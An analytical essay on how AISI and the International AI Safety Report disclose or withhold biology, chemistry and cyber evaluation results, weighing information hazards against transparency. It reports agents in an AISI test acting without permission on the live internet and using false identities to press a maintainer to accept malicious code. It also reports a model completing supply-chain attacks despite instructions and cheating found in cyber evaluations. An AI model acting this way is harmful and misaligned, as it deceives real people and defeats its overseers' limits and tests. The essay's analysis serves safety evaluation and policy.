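AI agents, which can carry out tasks with little supervision, may also be making the names of tools more useful to people without training. In the Report, Bengio and colleagues noted that little research had examined how far chat interfaces make biological tools more accessible. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) has since found that agents can perform the first steps of using such tools, which could reduce the expertise a person needs. The paper did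 not establish that agents can design something dangerous, and it recommends further testing of that ability.

Both arguments are reasonable, but they apply to different kinds of paper. A study of how well chatbots answer virology questions gives an attacker very little help, and readers need the reference to check the claim. A paper that introduces a downloadable design tool leads directly to the tool. For these tools, the report could instead cite a survey such as the Global Risk Index, as it did for the 23% figure, though readers would then find it harder to check claims about any particular tool.

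### How the text changed between editions

The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) cited several public works on AI and biological weapons, including the Centre for Long-Term Resilience's study of how AI could assist weapon development. That study, the source of the diagram in the February 2026 Report, had been in the series' references for almost two years when the diagram appeared.

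The first full edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), published in January 2025, stated that AI was lowering some barriers to weapons development for both novices and experts. Its summary was unusually clear about what was missing, listing three kinds of evidence that remained confidential "to prevent misuse": evidence about malicious actors, about the technical bottlenecks they face, and about AI safety assessments relating to biological weapons. The report also stated that testing was often prohibited. The corresponding sentence in the 2026 edition mentions only evaluation results and gives a vaguer reason, "sensitivity concerns", although Box 2.3 provides more detail.

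The First Key Update, published in October 2025 as *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), has a much shorter passage on biology than the 2026 edition, covering some of the same evidence.

| Detail | First Key Update, October 2025 | Second edition, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Model behind the 94% result | "Current language models" | OpenAI's o3 |
| Ways past filters | One | Three |
| Toxins named | None | One |
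| Specialised biological tools named | None | Two |
| Share of tools with high misuse potential | Not given | 23%, of which 61.5% fully open source |
| Test questions | None | None |
| Working procedures | None | None |

The text became more specific in those four months, and some of the changes were clearly improvements. The First Key Update's phrase "current language models" implied that models in general had outperformed the virologists, whereas the 2026 edition attributes the result to o3. But the 2026 edition omits a few details from the First Key Update, which noted that virologists considered the tested knowledge rare, that many of the available studies lacked peer review or independent replication, and that AI-designed proteins could help make viruses resistant to treatment.

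The 2026 report had more space, and several of its new figures were available in public sources, so its extra detail does not necessarily mean a more relaxed approach to information hazards. It used the space mostly for examples and statistics, and described test design in almost as little detail as before.

### Being concrete about withheld evidence

In the executive summary of the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues say they set out what is known about AI risks "as concretely as possible while highlighting remaining gaps". In the section on biological and chemical risks, they highlight one such gap by acknowledging that some evaluation results are "withheld entirely due to sensitivity concerns".

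But the report does not say how many results are being withheld, whether companies or governments are withholding them, or whether they are more worrying than the published ones. Bengio and colleagues say it is unclear whether existing evaluations underestimate or overestimate the risk, partly because most of them assess one tool at a time and a real attacker might combine several. Withheld results add to this uncertainty, and policymakers cannot correct for them without knowing whether they would raise or lower the estimated risk.

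Information hazards explain only some of the gaps. Ho and Berg found that AI companies often left out details that seemed harmless to publish, such as who had tried to get dangerous answers from a model and whether the testers had done enough to bring out its full ability. The Report could have surveyed companies and institutes on how many evaluations each had run and how many each had published, and printed their answers or refusals.

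## How the UK institute reports biology and chemistry tests

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that AI systems now outscore scientists on some laboratory topics, but it does not print the tasks. Instead, it compares models with human experts, labels tasks by scientific field, gives marks for long answers on a ten-point scale and leaves a virus unnamed. These methods keep dangerous content out quite well. Most of the omitted information that a policymaker would want is harmless, such as how long the experts had to answer or how often people succeeded without AI.

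### Scores relative to experts

AISI developed two private sets of open-ended questions, one for biology and one for chemistry, with more than 280 questions in each. They cover experiment design, the output of computational tools, laboratory techniques and general knowledge. The report omits the questions and charts each model's score divided by the experts' score, so 1.0 means the model matched the experts. In 2022 models scored 40% below the experts in biology, and by 2025 the best scored up to 60% above them.

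That 60% is relative to the experts' average of 38% on the biology questions, not a difference in percentage points. The best model therefore scored about 61% (38% × 1.6), so it still fell short on roughly four questions in ten.

AISI publishes the experts' scores, so anyone can use them to calculate the absolute score from the relative one. The relative scale therefore protects no information, but it helps people who have never seen the test interpret the results.

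The scale makes biology and chemistry hard to compare, though. The chemistry experts averaged 48%, so a model that scored only 27% higher than they did would reach 61%. AISI's description of chemistry as "quickly catching up" with biology is true of the models' lead over experts, but the best chemistry model might already answer as large a share of its questions correctly as the best biology model does.

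AISI also gives separate results for troubleshooting questions, which ask why an experiment went wrong. Experts averaged 44% in biology and 38% in chemistry, and the best models scored almost 90% above the 44% baseline, or just under 84%. If the same model led on both measures, it must have scored below 61% on the other biology questions. Models therefore seem better at practical advice than at the other topics in the set, which matters for policy because novices often lack practical advice.

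Readers could misunderstand the troubleshooting result in two ways. In the main text, "absolute score 44%" comes straight after the claim about AI systems, but it is the experts' score. In the executive summary, AISI describes models as up to 90% better than experts at "providing troubleshooting support for wet lab experiments", which sounds like hands-on help in a lab, but the models answered written questions and other AI models marked the answers.

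### Who the experts were

A score measured relative to experts depends as much on the experts as on the model. AISI describes its baseline group as PhD holders "or equivalent professionals", such as people with four or more years in biosecurity policy. Someone with that background may know a lot about laboratory regulations but very little about troubleshooting a failed cell culture. AISI does not say how many participants came from policy, how long they had for each question, or whether they could search the web.

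These choices change what a score means. AISI researchers Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen explain in *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI* (2024) that experts with ample time and web access might represent the upper limit of human ability, while novices under time pressure are closer to an ordinary person working without AI.

The way people are paid can also affect the human baseline. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen considered paying a base fee for each answer and a bonus for each correct one, but they found that some people gave brief wrong answers to hard questions and moved on. Careless answers lower the baseline and make the models look better by comparison. For example, if the biology experts could have reached 50% with more effort, a model that scored 61% would have beaten them by about 22%, not 60%. It is unclear whether this problem affected the baselines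 in the Trends Report. Before large experiments, AISI asks colleagues how they would cheat the payment scheme.

Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen describe four possible marks: correct, partially correct, incorrect, and no answer, which covers refusals. AISI gives a single success rate in the Trends Report and does not explain how partial answers and refusals count towards it. A model that could have answered correctly but refused might therefore appear less capable than it is. AISI tested some models with different safeguards from the public versions, which may have reduced refusals, but it does not say which results this applies to.

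The 2024 post is a good example of how to share a method without hazardous detail. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen printed all the instructions they gave the automated marker except the two worked examples. This lets other researchers copy or criticise the marking system without teaching a would-be attacker any biology.

The Trends Report does fairly well against the checklist that McCaslin and colleagues drew up for AI developers after consulting 23 experts. AISI gives the number and type of questions and the experts' scores. But it does not include an example question with a model's response, which the checklist also calls for. AISI had more than 560 questions, some on general knowledge, so it could surely have found a harmless one.

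### A ten-point scale for protocols

A protocol is a set of step-by-step instructions for laboratory work. An expert may need several hours to write one, while a model needs seconds. AISI asks models to write protocols for procedures it calls dual-use, meaning people could use them for good or harm. It marks each protocol out of ten, and a score below five means at least one essential component is missing.

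Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink explained in *Long-Form Tasks* (2024), a post on AISI's method, that the scale is stricter than it looks. Experts write a rubric that lists the requirements for each score. An AI model checks the protocol against these requirements, starting with those for the lowest score, and stops at the first one the protocol fails to meet.

Suppose the testers from the baking contest ask for a sponge cake recipe, and the rubric includes an oven among the requirements for three points. Two recipes leave out the oven. One is otherwise perfect and the other also includes an inedible ingredient, but both score two. Pencharz and colleagues therefore also award partial credit for everything a recipe gets right. The Trends Report includes only the main score, which may understate how much a model helps skilled people, because they would notice the missing oven and correct the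 recipe.

AISI has good reason to keep the rubrics for dangerous procedures secret, because a complete, ordered list of requirements is close to being a protocol. A score out of ten does not reveal the list, but it still lets policymakers see that models began to pass the threshold in late 2024.

Outsiders cannot check whether the threshold is set correctly, but a harmless example shows why they might want to. Pencharz and colleagues published results for a task that asked models to explain how to make a petunia resistant to a pesticide without spreading the change to other plants. Petunias are not a security concern, so the researchers could name the models and describe parts of the rubric. The automated marker rated 86% of the protocols from OpenAI's o1-preview as feasible and 61% of those from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

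Human experts then checked a small sample of the protocols that the automated marker had passed, and gave lower marks to more than 70% of them. The main cause was that the experts required one component to be named explicitly, while the automated marker tended to accept a vaguer description. Pencharz and colleagues were not sure that this requirement mattered for success, so the experts' marks may have been too harsh. They do not report how many protocols fell below five. Still, the share of "feasible" protocols can evidently depend a lot on how strictly markers apply one line of the rubric.

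By the time of the Trends Report, AISI had improved on this by trying some protocols in a real laboratory. It says this confirmed the feasibility of "select protocols", but does not say how many it tried, how it chose them, or whether any failed. Publishing these facts would not tell anyone how to carry out a procedure. Three successes out of three would be encouraging evidence for the scale, but much weaker than thirty out of thirty.

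AISI also compares the protocols with those of experts in a chart at the front of the report, but does not state the experts' score. The chart's axis runs below zero, so it presumably shows the difference in points on the ten-point scale. In the biology questions, "relative to experts" means a ratio, and a reader who assumes the same here would misread the chart.

### Tasks without names

AISI labels its three protocol tasks only as bacteriology, virology and chemistry. It also labels a second group of tasks only by field, two as bacteriology and one as virology. These tasks combine a picture with a question a novice might ask in the laboratory, for example about contamination, bacterial colonies in a dish or the reading on an instrument. AISI gives expert baselines of 42%, 48% and 64% for them. A model first beat the experts in the second quarter of 2025, on two of the three tasks.

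The labels hide which organism and procedure each task involves, which an attacker could use. But they make it hard to judge how relevant a task is to weapons. Virology includes both routine student exercises and work on dangerous pathogens, and a model that does well on the exercises may be far from able to help with the dangerous work, so policymakers have to trust that AISI chose tasks that resemble what an attacker would need to do.

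Anonymous tasks also make it harder to follow progress from one edition to the next. If AISI replaced its virology task with an easier one and kept the label, the scores would jump and nobody outside AISI could tell why. AISI could solve this by giving each task a permanent code and announcing when it retires a task.

AISI seems to have become more cautious about naming viruses. In their 2024 post, Pencharz and colleagues described two tasks besides the petunia one, and named a virus in one of them. The Trends Report doesn't name any. It is too late to withdraw the name if AISI now considers it sensitive, and if AISI doesn't, the Trends Report could have included at least one concrete example.

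### Fragments of an unnamed virus

A plasmid is a ring of DNA used in genetic engineering and other areas of biology. AISI tests whether models can design one on a computer by finding the right DNA sequences and combining them in a file. In the easy version, AISI gives the model the database references for the sequences. In the hard version, it asks for the fragments of a virus without saying which fragments the model needs or how to find them.

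AISI publishes the success rates for both versions but leaves out the virus. Models now succeed every time on the easy version and are improving on the hard one, but still struggle to design a whole plasmid.

Leaving out the virus's name protects the public more clearly than any other omission in the report. Naming it would turn a general finding about database searches into a statement that AI can find the parts of a particular virus. In Bostrom's terms, that would be an attention hazard.

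Because AISI keeps the virus secret, readers cannot tell how hard the test was. A model would probably find the sequences of a well-documented virus more easily than those of an obscure one. AISI could run the same test on a harmless virus and publish it in full, as it did with the petunias. Readers would then know what the test involves, and AISI could report separately whether models did better or worse on the secret virus.

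AISI also writes that AI help "might now" shorten plasmid design from weeks to days. It supports this by explaining what AI agents can do but gives no measured times, so the claim is best read as a judgement by AISI's experts rather than a test result. Measured times would be fairly safe to publish, since they wouldn't reveal what the plasmid contains.

AISI reports the strength of safeguards in a similar way, by giving the time an expert needed to get around them for biological requests. This took 10 minutes for one model and more than seven hours for another released six months later. AISI does not explain the method the expert used.

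### What an odds ratio of 4.7 means

The most important biology result in the Trends Report comes from a study in which AISI asked non-experts to write a protocol for viral recovery, which Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* (2025) describes as recreating a virus from scratch. Some participants used frontier AI models, and others had only the internet. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times higher with AI, with a confidence interval of 2.8 to 7.9. Because the whole interval is well above 1, the value for no difference, chance is an unlikely explanation.

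Odds are successes divided by failures, so they differ from probabilities. In the baking trial, 20 amateurs succeeded and 80 failed with the internet alone, so the odds were 0.25. With AI, 30 succeeded and 70 failed, so the odds were about 0.43. The odds ratio is 0.43 divided by 0.25, or about 1.7, although the AI group was only 1.5 times as likely to succeed.

The gap between the two measures grows as success becomes more common. To turn AISI's odds ratio into a probability, we need the base rate, which is the share of people who succeeded with the internet alone. If it was 20%, the odds would be 0.25, and multiplying by 4.7 gives odds of 1.175. Dividing 1.175 by 2.175 gives a probability of 54%. The table repeats this calculation for other base rates.

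| Success with internet alone (assumed) | Success with AI | Range from the confidence interval | Times as likely with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 3% to 7% | 4.5 |
| 5% | 20% | 13% to 29% | 4.0 |
| 20% | 54% | 41% to 66% | 2.7 |
| 50% | 82% | 74% to 89% | 1.6 |

The odds ratio of 4.7 is compatible with every row, but a policymaker might respond differently to each. In the first, nearly all novices fail even with AI. In the third, most novices fail without AI and most succeed with it. In the last, half could already succeed without AI, so restricting AI models would remove only part of the problem. Whatever the success rate without AI, an odds ratio of 4.7 corresponds to an increase of at most 37 percentage points.

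Transformer, a news site that covers AI, reported that AI makes non-experts "almost five times more likely" to write a feasible protocol. This would be roughly right if 1% of non-experts succeeded without AI. If 20% did, the claim would imply a 94% success rate with AI, when the true figure would be 54%. If 50% did, the claim would be impossible, because the rate with AI would have to exceed 100%. The mistake is easy to make, and AISI could have prevented it by printing the success rates with and without AI.

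The width of the confidence interval helps narrow down the missing base rate, because larger studies produce narrower intervals. If AISI compared two groups of equal size, judged one protocol per person and calculated a standard 95% interval, each group must have had at least about 130 people. A base rate of 5% would require about 390 people per group, and a base rate of 1% about 1,800. Uplift studies are expensive, so a base rate of 1% seems unlikely. This rough estimate would fail if each participant wrote several protocols or if AISI adjusted the result for participants' experience.

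AISI may have given the odds ratio simply because the usual statistical method for yes-or-no results produces one. Publishing the base rate too would give attackers little new information and would help other readers a lot. There is a possible safety argument for withholding it, because attackers could infer from a high rate that the internet is enough, or from a low rate that they need AI. But AISI had already published a result showing that AI is useful.

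The base rate does not appear in the Trends Report, AISI's summary of its findings or the AI Security Institute's factsheet. No post listed on AISI's blog up to 26 October 2026 mentions the study in its title. AISI may have published the figure elsewhere, for example in an academic paper.

AISI does not say whether people or an AI model marked the novices' protocols, which matters because the automated marker was so lenient in the petunia case. It also does not say how much scientific education the "non-experts" had. The base rate might be much higher for biology undergraduates than for people who gave up science at school.

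The study measured whether novices could write instructions, not whether they could carry them out. AISI says that in internal studies, novices have also succeeded at hard laboratory tasks using AI. In the UK government's press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025), ministers and officials presented the report as putting "hard numbers" behind the debate. The release also states that the report is not an assessment of real-world risk. Both descriptions are fair for the question sets, but "hard numbers" does not describe the laboratory finding, for which AISI gives no success rates.

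### Compared with May 2024

AISI's first published results, from May 2024, covered much weaker models and fewer kinds of test. AISI put more than 600 private questions to five models, which it identified only by colours. The questions covered basic biology, advanced biology, advanced chemistry, and automating biology, which includes laboratory robots and outsourcing. Most models did about as well as human experts.

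| Detail | May 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Question sets | Over 600 questions in four areas | Two sets of over 280 questions |
| Models | Five, each with a colour name | Best result to date, with no model names |
| Scores | Shares correct, partially correct and incorrect | Score relative to experts, plus the experts' absolute score |
| Experts' conditions | Web search and up to an hour per question | Not given |
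| Number of experts per question or area | Given | Not given |
| Agreement between automated and human marking | Given | Not given |
| Test questions | None | None |
| Other biology and chemistry tests | None | Protocols, images, plasmid design and a study of novices |

The 2024 post was clearly better at describing its method. It reported, for example, that only two experts answered each basic biology question, while 11 each answered some of the advanced ones. It also reported how reliable the automated marker was. In less than 1% of cases, the marker accepted an answer that human experts had rejected, but it often disagreed with them about partially correct answers. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means the agreement expected by chance, it scored 0.52 against human markers, who scored 0.8 against one another.

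AISI also described what the models were good and bad at. One model beat the experts at suggesting experimental approaches in advanced biology, while some models made up commands when asked to program laboratory robots. These comments gave readers a sense of the models' abilities without revealing any test questions. The Trends Report has fewer such comments.

Part of the change fits the Frontier Model Forum's view that evaluators should publish less when findings are more worrying. A 2024 model that could match a biologist on a written test was less alarming than one that helps novices write viral protocols. But this cannot explain why AISI stopped publishing time limits and marking accuracy, which are no more sensitive for a strong model than for a weak one. AISI more likely left them out because it wrote the Trends Report for a general audience and expected specialists to follow the links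 to its posts on method. Those posts describe AISI's usual methods, but specialists would still need the conditions behind each published baseline.

The government announced in December 2025 that the Trends Report would become a regular publication, but AISI's blog lists no second edition up to 26 October 2026. Only two of the blog's 2026 posts are labelled "Chem-Bio". Both were published on 26 October and are about specialised biological AI tools. In one, AISI tested whether coding agents could rebuild such tools from limited published information. If they can, attempts to control access to the tools would be less effective.

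In the other post, AISI examined protein models whose developers had removed hazardous data before training. It found that this safeguard worked and was selective, but further training might undo it. Judging by AISI's summaries, neither post updates the scores for general-purpose models, so the newest model in AISI's published biology and chemistry results may still be one from October 2025. During the same months, AISI published cyberattack results for several named models, including Claude Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K3.

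## Why reports on cyberattacks say more

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has written more openly about cyberattacks than about biology only since 2026, when it began publishing posts on how well particular models could attack simulated computer networks. The posts give the number of completed attacks, the computing budget and the defences that the simulation lacked. AISI's Trends Report of December 2025 had given the number of biology questions and the experts' scores, but no such figures for its cyber tasks.

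Some openness about cyberattacks is justified because companies can patch software flaws, defenders need to know what they face, simulated networks belong to nobody, and security researchers have an established custom for disclosing weaknesses. These reasons may explain part of the difference, but not all of it, because much of the extra detail about cyber tests would be just as safe in a report on biology.

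### Flags, steps and completed attacks

Many of AISI's cyber tests are capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must exploit a weakness in a computer system to retrieve a hidden piece of text, the "flag". AISI grades them by the experience a human would need. According to AISI, models succeeded at apprentice-level tasks less than 9% of the time in late 2023, while the best models in 2025 succeeded 50% of the time. That year AISI also tested the first model to complete an expert-level task, which typically requires more than ten years of experience. These difficulty levels help policymakers in the same way as the expert baselines in biology, and AISI can report them without revealing anything about a particular weakness.

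A capture-the-flag challenge tests a skill in isolation, while a cyber range is a simulated network in which a model must carry out a longer attack. The range in the Trends Report had nine flags, but AISI charted only the first three and does not explain why it left out the other six. Models increasingly captured the easiest of the three but rarely the other two. AISI tested the charted flags separately, so a model that failed an early flag may still have been able to attempt a later one, and readers cannot assume that models scored zero on the other six.

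AISI was more open about how it had improved the software that connects a model to its tools. Two weeks of work raised one model's success rate by nearly ten percentage points, and AISI listed the parts it had changed but did not publish the new instructions. For a biology study, the Frontier Model Forum would share even an outline of such improvements only within trusted networks.

AISI had already discussed its range design in public. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explained that ordinary capture-the-flag challenges were too simple and unrealistic for advanced AI systems, and described the institute's move to custom-built networks. One of these, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a company, from reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete it.

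In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish this range, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model. It also succeeded at 73% of expert-level capture-the-flag tasks. But the range had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks after being given access to them.

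OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then finished the same range, also in 3 of 10 attempts. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* repeats the caveat that the network had no active defences. Digital Today dates AISI's report to 30 April and gives success rates of 71.4% for GPT-5.5 and 68.6% for Mythos Preview on the hardest capture-the-flag tasks. The Mythos Preview figure is lower than the earlier 73%, perhaps because AISI had changed the tasks or the number of runs.

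In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added results for a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, twice the earlier version's rate. If the two versions were equally good, chance alone could produce a gap this large in about a quarter of such comparisons. The newer version also finished a second range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, which is a stronger sign of progress because no model had finished it before. Readers can make these checks because AISI printed the counts, which it did not do for its study of novices writing virus protocols.

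AISI also tracks the length of the tasks that models can complete, measured by the time a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, which is almost threefold growth in a year. By February 2026 it estimated a doubling every 4.7 months, or almost sixfold growth in a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, but AISI did not know whether they marked the start of a faster trend.

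AISI explained these estimates unusually well. They refer to tasks that a model completes 80% of the time with a fixed computing budget, which AISI keeps low so that it can compare models over time. Human experts had timed over a third of the tasks, and experts estimated how long the rest would take. Only six tasks would take a person eight hours or more. Omitting any one model would have put the February estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The post does not give the total number of tasks, although publishing it would be equally harmless.

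The scores may need correction. In July 2026 AISI announced that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so a model can capture a flag without having the skill the test was meant to measure.

### An attack on real people

AISI had a harder reporting problem that summer, when AI agents in one of its tests targeted people outside the simulation. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers (filters against misuse). Between 25 and 28 July, agents acted without permission on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

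The post's figures show that the overall rate of about 8% (10 of 122 runs) is misleading. Both of GPT-5.6 Sol's actions occurred in one of its 35 runs, so Mythos 5 must account for the other nine runs, or 21% of its 43. Most of the 19 actions belonged to one sustained effort by one agent, so they were not 19 separate incidents.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to press a maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused. AISI describes this in general terms but does not print the code or the messages. It names the models and GitHub, the website that hosted the project, but not the project itself.

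AISI identifies the people affected only by role, as a "human maintainer" and "a member of the public" who opened the suspicious code in a secure environment. Before publishing, it worked with GitHub to remove what the agent had left behind and to notify the users the agent had contacted. These steps protected the people involved from curious readers and further attacks, although anyone who followed the project in July might still recognise the story.

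AISI writes that it found no "resulting real-world harm", but that some actions had a limited real-world effect. It does not define harm in the post. Someone who receives deceptive messages from an AI agent has at least lost time, and may trust strangers less. Willison (2026) quotes more careful wording from the technical report, which describes the activity as directed at "what were, in practice, real people and organisations". The words "in practice" allow for AISI's uncertainty about whether the agents understood that they had left the simulation.

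AISI disclosed its own mistakes. It had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran, and errors in some prompts led agents to treat the task as impossible within the rules. According to OpenAI, the prompt listed the networks agents could attack and several systems that were off limits, but did not explain how agents could use the internet. Out-Law reports that some commentators suspected a publicity stunt to show off the developers' models. AISI's admissions make that less likely. It also planned an outside review by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems.

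In September, AISI published a test of similar behaviour in a simulation. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack, planting malicious code in software that others rely on, in 29.2% of runs. The rate was 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). If AISI ran GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol equally often, the smallest number of runs that fits both percentages is 48 each, with 14 and 3 completed attacks. Chance would rarely produce a difference that large.

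Help Net Security describes the kinds of deception involved but includes no code or wording that a reader could reuse. It also gives details that help readers interpret the result. GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes took as approval. Even after AISI rewrote the instructions to narrow the scope, the model occasionally completed an attack. AISI's main caveat was that the model may have noticed signs of a simulation and behaved differently as a result.

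| AISI publication | What it describes | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Trends Report, December 2025 | Success by skill level; results for three of nine flags; areas of improvement in the testing software | The other six flags; the vulnerabilities; the prompts |
| Mythos Preview post, April 2026 | Completions, average steps, computing budget, missing defences | The vulnerabilities; the prompts; instructions for completing the steps |
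| Post on the pace of progress, May 2026 | Doubling times, how AISI estimated them, completions on two ranges | The tasks themselves and their total number |
| Incident report post, August 2026 | Numbers of runs and actions, an outline of the behaviour, AISI's own errors | The project, the people, the messages and the malicious code |

### A hardened network and a judgement of likelihood

AISI published its most detailed description of a cyber range on 1 December 2026. The range, "Zero Energy", simulates the network of a fictional research company, with strong security controls and no planted route for an attacker. AISI built it with the security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its design. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) relays how the network was divided, which protections it used, and what the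 models had to obtain.

Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Succeeding in 12 out of 12 runs doesn't prove that a model always succeeds, because one with a true success rate of 78% would succeed in all 12 about one time in twenty.

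Engadget's headline, *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, gives the time of the fastest run. The median run took about 15 hours and cost $168, which is a better guide to what an attacker could expect. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range. It also wrote that the models' capabilities "likely exceed what we have shared in this blog", meaning that the test showed the least the models could do, not that AISI was hiding stronger results.

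AISI's caveats are unusually specific. It disclosed that an important Windows protection was switched off, the systems lacked recent security updates, and nobody was watching for intruders. A configuration error also gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended. Without these details, readers might conclude that the models could break into any well-run company.

In a companion post, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, considered it possible and "perhaps likely" that the newest models could compromise some UK companies' networks on their own, according to Help Net Security. He based this on the security practices the NCSC commonly encounters. He also thought open-weight models with comparable abilities would likely appear during 2027.

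Haigh's wording gives readers information that the test could not, because testing on a range cannot show how many real networks resemble it. It also does not reveal which organisations are weak. But outsiders cannot check it, since "perhaps likely" has no number attached and the NCSC's knowledge of real networks is mostly private. A similar judgement about biology would help policymakers a lot. AISI's Trends Report contains scores for virus-related tasks but does not estimate how likely an AI-assisted attempt is to succeed.

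### How far apart the two subjects are

| Rung | AISI on biology and chemistry, December 2025 | AISI on cyberattacks, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Risk category | Stated | Stated |
| 2. Type of task | Laboratory questions, protocols, plasmid design | Exploiting weaknesses, taking over a network |
| 3. Score | Best result relative to experts | Completed attacks and average steps for each model |
| 4. Test design | Number of questions and a ten-point scale, but not the experts' conditions | Number of steps, human time, computing budget, missing defences |
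| 5. Test question | None | None |
| 6. Named agent or target | None | Fictional networks; GitHub in the incident report |
| 7. Working procedure | None | None, but an outline of one attempted attack |

The biggest differences are on the third and fourth rungs, where the danger is low in both subjects. AISI's rules for the most dangerous material are quite similar for the two subjects, since it does not publish working attacks or the weaknesses in its cyber ranges. The usual explanations for the differences mostly concern details that AISI withholds anyway.

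### Patches and systems that cannot have them

Publishing a software flaw does much less harm once the company has fixed it, but a toxin can't be fixed in this way. Anthropic relied on software being fixable when it let technology vendors use Mythos Preview to find and repair weaknesses in their products, under a scheme called Project Glasswing. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* reports Anthropic's claim that the model had discovered thousands of previously unknown flaws, some decades old.

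The age of those flaws also shows the weakness of the argument, because a flaw can go unrepaired for decades. Repair takes longest where organisations depend on old equipment. The NCSC now wants organisations to deal with vulnerabilities "within hours, not days" and to take offline any old system that they cannot scan, patch or monitor, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. A hospital with an old medical scanner may be unable to do either, so a published flaw in such a system could stay useful to attackers for years.

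How much AISI discloses does not seem to depend on how easily a system can be patched. Industrial systems are often hard to update, yet AISI reported the number of completions for Cooling Tower, which concerns operational technology (the computers that control physical equipment), just as it did for The Last Ones, the simulated company. It published a progress chart only for The Last Ones, but caution is probably not the reason, because it also referred readers to a paper with more detail on both ranges.

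Open-weight models are another exception, because a patch does not reach copies that people have already downloaded. AISI reported that two of them, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, roughly matched the cyber ability of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. A would-be attacker could learn from this which downloadable models are worth trying. The Global Risk Index avoided giving this kind of hint by not naming biological tools. AISI probably added little danger, because both models were already well known, but patching cannot justify the disclosure.

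### What defenders can use

A network administrator can act on a warning about cyberattacks, while most people can do little about a warning that AI systems understand virology. This is a good reason to publish details that affect what defenders do. The August incident report warned software maintainers to expect false identities and coordinated pressure, so they can be more careful about approving code from strangers.

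The argument works less well for the test results. AISI followed its April findings with advice to install updates, control access, configure systems securely and keep logs. Haigh acknowledged in December that his own advice was not new either. An administrator could follow all this advice without knowing that a model had completed 22 of 32 steps. The numbers are more useful to people who set budgets, since an attack that costs $168 justifies more spending on defence than one that costs a million dollars.

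Admitting what a test lacked is also safer in cybersecurity than in biology. When AISI explains that a protection was switched off, administrators learn to check that theirs is on. If AISI explained which difficult step its virology task omitted, it might show an attacker which step mattered most. This is a strong reason to keep some limitations of biology tests vague, but it does not apply to the number of participants or the time experts had to answer.

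### Simulated networks and real weaknesses

AISI describes its ranges as simulated networks in which experts have arranged vulnerabilities into a chain. The company in The Last Ones is fictional, so a list of its computers would not expose a real target. A laboratory protocol written for a test, however, works equally well for a weapon.

This defence is weaker for Zero Energy. AISI did not plant a route into the research systems, so the models had to find their own way through realistic security controls. Some of what they discovered might work on real networks, at least those without the latest updates. Help Net Security reports that the models devised new techniques and built their own tools. AISI could safely publish the company's fictional layout, but not necessarily a transcript of how the models got through it. As ranges become more realistic, AISI will have to withhold more of what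 happens inside them.

Biologists can also choose artificial tasks, as AISI did with its petunias. How much evaluators can publish therefore depends on the tasks they choose as well as the subject.

### Coordinated disclosure

Security researchers who find a flaw commonly tell the vendor privately, allow time for a repair, and then publish. AISI followed a version of this custom in August, notifying GitHub before publishing its post. The American institute CAISI did something similar with two flaws in a ChatGPT product. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) later disclosed that the resulting attack had worked about half the time.

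The custom gives evaluators an accepted way to publish unfavorable findings, but it works only if someone can fix the problem. No vendor can fix a model's general skill at attacking networks, because the same skills that help it find flaws also make it useful to defenders. Vendors also cannot stop people from trusting a convincing stranger.

It is also unclear how well the custom suits the safeguards on AI systems. In September 2025 the NCSC and AISI welcomed schemes that invite outsiders to report ways around these safeguards. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* lists questions the two bodies left open, including how to judge the severity of a weakness, what to do when it affects several companies' models, and how public the schemes should be. The two bodies' joint post recommends that reports be easy to reproduce, which helps developers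 but would also help attackers if the reports became public.

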